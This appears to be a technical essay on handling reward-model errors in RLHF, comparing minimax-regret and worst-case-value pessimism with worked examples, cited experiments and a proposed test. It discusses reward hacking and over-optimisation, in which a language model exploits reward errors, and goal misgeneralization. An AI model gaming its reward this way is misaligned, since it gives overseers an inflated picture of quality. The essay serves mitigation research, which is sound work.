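Developers often train language models on a reward learned from people's comparisons, and this reward always contains errors. These models are therefore a practical test of whether an agent should guard against low return or large regret.

### Reward models and over-optimisation

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a neural network called a reward model to their choices. The usual assumption is that a person prefers response a to response b with probability

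1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))),

where r is the reward model's score. With a difference of 1, people choose the better response 73% of the time. Like demonstrations, these comparisons can't reveal a constant added to the scores of all responses to a prompt.

Developers then train the language model to write responses with high scores. This is an MDP with a single step. The prompt is the state and the complete response is the action, so the frequencies are the probabilities of the responses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is the average score minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. KL divergence measures how far the probabilities have moved from the reference model's. Without this penalty, the language model may exploit the reward model's errors.

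The penalty limits the damage from reward errors but doesn't correct them. The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 1, overrating a response by 5 points makes its probability relative to the other responses about 148 times too high.

If training continues long enough, the learned score can keep rising while real quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite a controlled study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for real quality. Its ratings of the trained model rose and then fell, while the training score kept rising. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without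 knowing the data distribution* (2026) attributes the problem to a lack of pessimism, since training treats the estimated reward as exact.

### One problem for each prompt

Wang and colleagues keep the learned scores but minimise the worst-case regret around them. They start with a set of distributions over rewards, limited by Wasserstein distance. As in Xu and Mannor's rule, only the mean reward matters, so a simpler set is enough. If a prompt has n possible responses with learned scores r₁, …, rₙ, the set contains all scores s₁, …, sₙ with

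|s₁ − r₁| + … + |sₙ − rₙ| ≤ θ,

where θ is a budget for the total error.

Each prompt has its own budget, and the total regret is an average over prompts. If the language model could set its probabilities for each prompt independently, the problem would split exactly into one problem per prompt. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so the split is only approximate. Separate budgets also don't account for links between errors on different prompts. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers probably does so on most prompts.

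Minimax regret over a polytope of rewards is NP-hard in general, but here there are only n deterministic policies to compare with, one per response. Let pᵢ be the probability of response i. To make response i look as much better than the policy as possible, the adversary spends the whole budget on raising its score. The policy also benefits whenever it gives that response, so its maximum regret is

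max over i of [ rᵢ + θ(1 − pᵢ) ] − Σ pⱼ rⱼ.

Keeping rᵢ − θpᵢ at or below a level t for every response requires pᵢ ≥ (rᵢ − t)/θ. The policy gives each response this minimum probability and adds the remainder to the top response. Lowering t reduces the first term but moves probability from the top response to worse ones. The optimization lowers t until the reduction no longer exceeds the resulting loss, or until the minimum probabilities add up to 1. Wang and colleagues call this a water-filling solution, with t as the water level.

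Under worst-case value, the adversary instead lowers the score of the most probable response by θ, so the guaranteed return is Σ pᵢ rᵢ − θ max pᵢ. The best policy divides the probability equally among the k highest-scoring responses, where k maximises their average score minus θ/k.

### A case with three responses

Suppose that three responses score 3, 2 and 0, and that θ = 2. To minimise regret, the first two need probabilities of at least (3 − t)/2 and (2 − t)/2, which add up to 1 when t = 1.5. The three probabilities are then 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The worst-case values for k = 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 1.5 and 1, so maximising worst-case value means choosing k = 2, which gives the first two responses a probability of 0.5 each.

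| Policy | Probabilities | Average score | Guaranteed return | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the scores | 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimax regret | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Worst-case value | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The worst-case value policy has a higher maximum regret than a policy that treats the scores as correct. If the first response is really worth 5, the worst-case value policy gets an average reward of 3.5, so its regret is 1.5.

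With a budget below 1, both methods always give the first response. Between 1 and 5, the worst-case method splits the probability evenly between the first two responses, while the regret method gradually lowers the first response's share from 1 to 0.6. Above 5, the worst-case method gives each response a third, and the regret method approaches the same split as the budget grows. Completely distrusting the scores is therefore useless under either criterion, because it spreads the probability evenly over all possible strings of text, most of which are gibberish.

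Adding a constant to all three scores changes neither policy, because the set moves with the scores, so the usual complaint that maximin depends on zero points doesn't apply to this comparison.

### When the scores rank responses correctly

Wang and colleagues compare the two policies when the learned scores are all different and rank the responses to a prompt correctly, even if the sizes of the scores are wrong. They prove that, for the same budget, the minimax-regret policy's true average reward is at least as high as the worst-case value policy's. The proof shows that, for every j, the regret policy gives the top j responses at least as much probability as the value policy does. In the example, the difference in average reward is a quarter of the gap between the true rewards of the first two responses.

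The theorem is weaker support for the regret method than it seems. If the ranking is correct, the best policy always gives the top-ranked response, and any hedging lowers the true reward. The regret method does better because it hedges less at a given budget. In the example, a worst-case value method with a budget below 1 would do better than either policy in the theorem.

Over-optimisation happens when the ranking is wrong, especially among the highest-scoring responses. The theorem doesn't cover the case where the second response is really better than the first. In that case, the worst-case value policy does better because it gives the second response twice as often.

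### The language-model experiment

A training algorithm can't list every possible response, so Wang and colleagues adapted GRPO, a standard method that samples a group of responses to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score, divides by the standard deviation, and makes the responses with above-average scores more likely. Before these steps, the regret method adds a bonus to high-scoring responses that have a low probability. The "hard" version gives the whole bonus to one response in the group. The "soft" version spreads the bonus over the group, and its budget grows as the model moves away from its starting point.

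The researchers trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters, sampling 16 responses per prompt, and repeated each run with five random seeds. A separate reward model, the judge, scored the results on 512 held-out prompts. The judge and the reward model used for training agreed on 85.7% of 5,000 response pairs. The table gives each method's highest average reward from the judge and the method's learned reward at the same point, both as improvements over the initial model.

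| Method | Peak reward from the judge | Learned reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, soft bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO, an older standard method | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret, hard bonus | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Five reward models, penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Five reward models, average score | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

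Regret did much better than value, but the researchers didn't tune the two methods equally. They tried 20 combinations of settings for the winning version alone, but used a fixed budget for the worst-case value method. With a budget of zero, that method would be the same as GRPO, which scored 1.27. Its score of 0.79 therefore shows that its budget was too large, but we can't tell from it how well the method would have done with a better one.

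Wang and colleagues also used the judge to label the pairs on which they fine-tuned the training reward model, and used its scores to calibrate the budget and tune other settings. Reporting each method's peak assumes that someone knows when to stop training, which requires a judge. No person rated the responses, so the experiment shows only that the method can reduce one reward model's disagreement with another.

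If the code follows the published formula for the soft bonus, the winning method may have applied very little of the correction, and its lead over GRPO would need another explanation. Under the formula, the bonuses add up to the full budget if all 16 responses in a group are equally likely. But if one response is 10,000 times less likely than the other 15, and all the scores are equal, the bonuses add up to less than 0.2% of the budget. The probabilities of whole responses often differ by much more than this. The hard version, which always applies the full bonus, scored below both GRPO and PPO.

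All the methods gave similar results with a larger reward model that agreed with the judge on 95.2% of pairs. They differed more with a weaker model that agreed on 73.6%, and over-optimisation was more severe. These results support using some correction when the learned reward is unreliable, but they do not settle whether to use value or regret.

### The case for pessimism about value

Training searches for responses with high scores, so it tends to find ones that the reward model overrates. A bonus for high-scoring but improbable responses may make this worse, whereas a penalty for uncertainty directly counters it.

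Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, base such a penalty on the standard error of each reward score. They fit a reward model to 42,306 comparisons from about 1,500 people, allowing some people's choices to be more reliable than others'. Their policy generates N responses and picks the one with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the score minus a multiple of its standard error, as in the percentile criterion for Gaussian rewards.

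They prove that, with n comparisons, the expected loss relative to the best of the N responses shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The bound depends on how well the comparisons cover the best responses, and it holds even if they contain little information about the others. This result is the strongest theoretical argument for pessimism about value, because nobody can collect comparisons for every bad response a language model might write.

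Wang and colleagues' bounds for their two criteria differ in a similar way. The bound for worst-case value depends on how well the data cover the best policy. The bound for regret depends on the differences between the best policy and every other policy that is optimal under some plausible reward. If these other policies resemble the best one, most of the uncertainty cancels and the regret bound can be tighter. But a single policy among them that relies on responses missing from the data can make the regret bound much looser.

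The experimental gains from the lower bounds were small. The researchers generated 128 responses to each of 805 prompts and scored them with another reward model. They compared four selection rules with and without the lower bound at five values of N, and the lower bound improved the result in 17 of the 20 comparisons. For the simplest rule, the gains were between 0.7% and 2.2%. The lower bound also didn't prevent over-optimisation. As N rose from 40 to 128, the average score fell from 295 to 244 with ordinary selection and from 300 to 250 with the lower bound.

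Another way to measure uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) finds that even reward models with identical configurations give inconsistent scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several ways of combining such scores from one formula,

−β log(average of exp(−r/β)).

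A very large β gives the average score, and a β close to zero gives the lowest. For Gaussian scores, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. For other distributions, that expression is only an approximation and can be poor. If eight models give a response a score of 1 and two give it −1, with β = 0.1 the exact formula gives −0.84, but the approximation gives −2.6, which is lower than any model's score. Like the k-of-N measures, these rules can't detect a mistake that all the models share.

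Pessimism can also be relative to a reference policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has a given correlation c with the learned reward in the situations that the reference policy visits. If the true reward is one of these, a policy that visits only those situations improves on the reference policy by at least

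c · m − √(1 − c²) · √(χ² − m²)

standard deviations of the true reward. Here m is the gain in learned reward, also in standard deviations, and χ² measures how far the frequencies have moved.

Suppose c = 0.8. A policy with m = 1 and χ² = 2 has a guaranteed improvement of 0.2. A policy further from the reference policy, with m = 2 and χ² = 13, may be 0.2 worse than the reference despite its higher learned reward. All the candidate rewards have the same average under the reference policy, so maximising the worst-case value here is the same as minimising the worst-case baseline regret.

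In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose control, a tomato-watering task and a language model, this approach achieved higher worst-case returns than an earlier method that penalises movement away from the reference policy. It was also competitive on the true reward. This second result is more informative because the approach directly optimises worst-case returns.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) suggests that pessimism about value need not hold a policy back. With a reward model fine-tuned to be pessimistic, the language model did better without a KL penalty than with one, even though it moved far from its starting point.

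But an agent that relies on lower confidence bounds tends to avoid the best option when that option has the fewest samples. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) analyses this problem for agents that start with existing data and then learn from experience. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) shows that choosing the highest lower bound isn't the best way to limit regret under a posterior, and gives a direct method with a better guarantee. These results favour minimising regret when missing a good option would lose a lot of reward. They matter less when most unfamiliar options are bad, as they are for a language model searching through unusual text.

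### Choosing environments instead of rewards

Some of the clearest experimental evidence for minimax regret comes from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies a different problem, where agents remain capable in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. For example, a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese.

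Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training mazes. Ignoring the cheese then lowers the average return by at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may produce a mouse that always goes to the corner. But its regret can be close to 1 in the unusual mazes, so an adversary that looks for high regret will choose those mazes for training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best average return on any mix of mazes.

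The adversary in this study picks mazes, not reward functions, and the researchers assume that the reward is reliable in every maze. The agent sees which maze it is in, so some policy has zero regret in all of them. An agent with an uncertain reward doesn't see which of the possible rewards is true, and usually no policy has zero regret under all of them. The theorem therefore supports using regret to choose training situations, but it doesn't show that regret protects an agent from a faulty reward.

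In the experiments, ordinary training on random mazes failed in two of three environments until about 10% of the mazes separated the two goals. With the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods still worked when only 1% of the mazes separated the goals. When the most flexible of these methods could compute the best achievable return exactly, it worked in all three environments at every nonzero share of such mazes tested.

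Regret was harder to estimate. A version that needed less computation treated the highest return so far in a maze as the best achievable one. In an environment with keys and chests, the agent was unlikely to get a high return by chance in the mazes that mattered, so these estimates were unreliable. With them, the most flexible method did worse than ordinary training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also show that training on worst-case value can teach the agent the wrong goal when some mazes allow only low returns. An adversary that minimizes return can keep choosing a maze with no solution, where the agent learns nothing.

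### An experiment that could decide

The first test could avoid training a language model. Researchers could collect 50 responses to each of several hundred prompts, ask many people to rate them all, and fit a reward model to a small part of the ratings. Because the list of responses is fixed, they could compute the exact policy for each criterion and score it with the remaining ratings. This would separate the effect of the criterion from the effect of the approximations that training requires. Each method should get the same number of attempts to tune its budget, on prompts excluded from the final comparison. The comparison should also include planning for the average reward and improvement over a reference policy.

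Some of the responses should come from a model that has already over-optimised the reward model, so that high scores are often wrong. If a tuned regret method still received better ratings on those prompts, the argument that training selects overrated responses would be much weaker. If it did better only where the scores ranked responses correctly, its advantage would come from hedging less. If tuning removed the difference, developers should focus more on the size of the budget than on the criterion.

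A second test would train larger models with the same code, fix the stopping point in advance, and use people as the final judges. It should report results separately for each group of raters, because an overall average measures neither the lowest return nor the largest regret. Researchers could estimate each group's best achievable reward by training another model on that group's ratings. Optimizing worst-case value should then do best for the group with the lowest return, and minimax regret for the group furthest short of its own best. If either method fails on its own measure, the cause is probably its uncertainty set or training algorithm.
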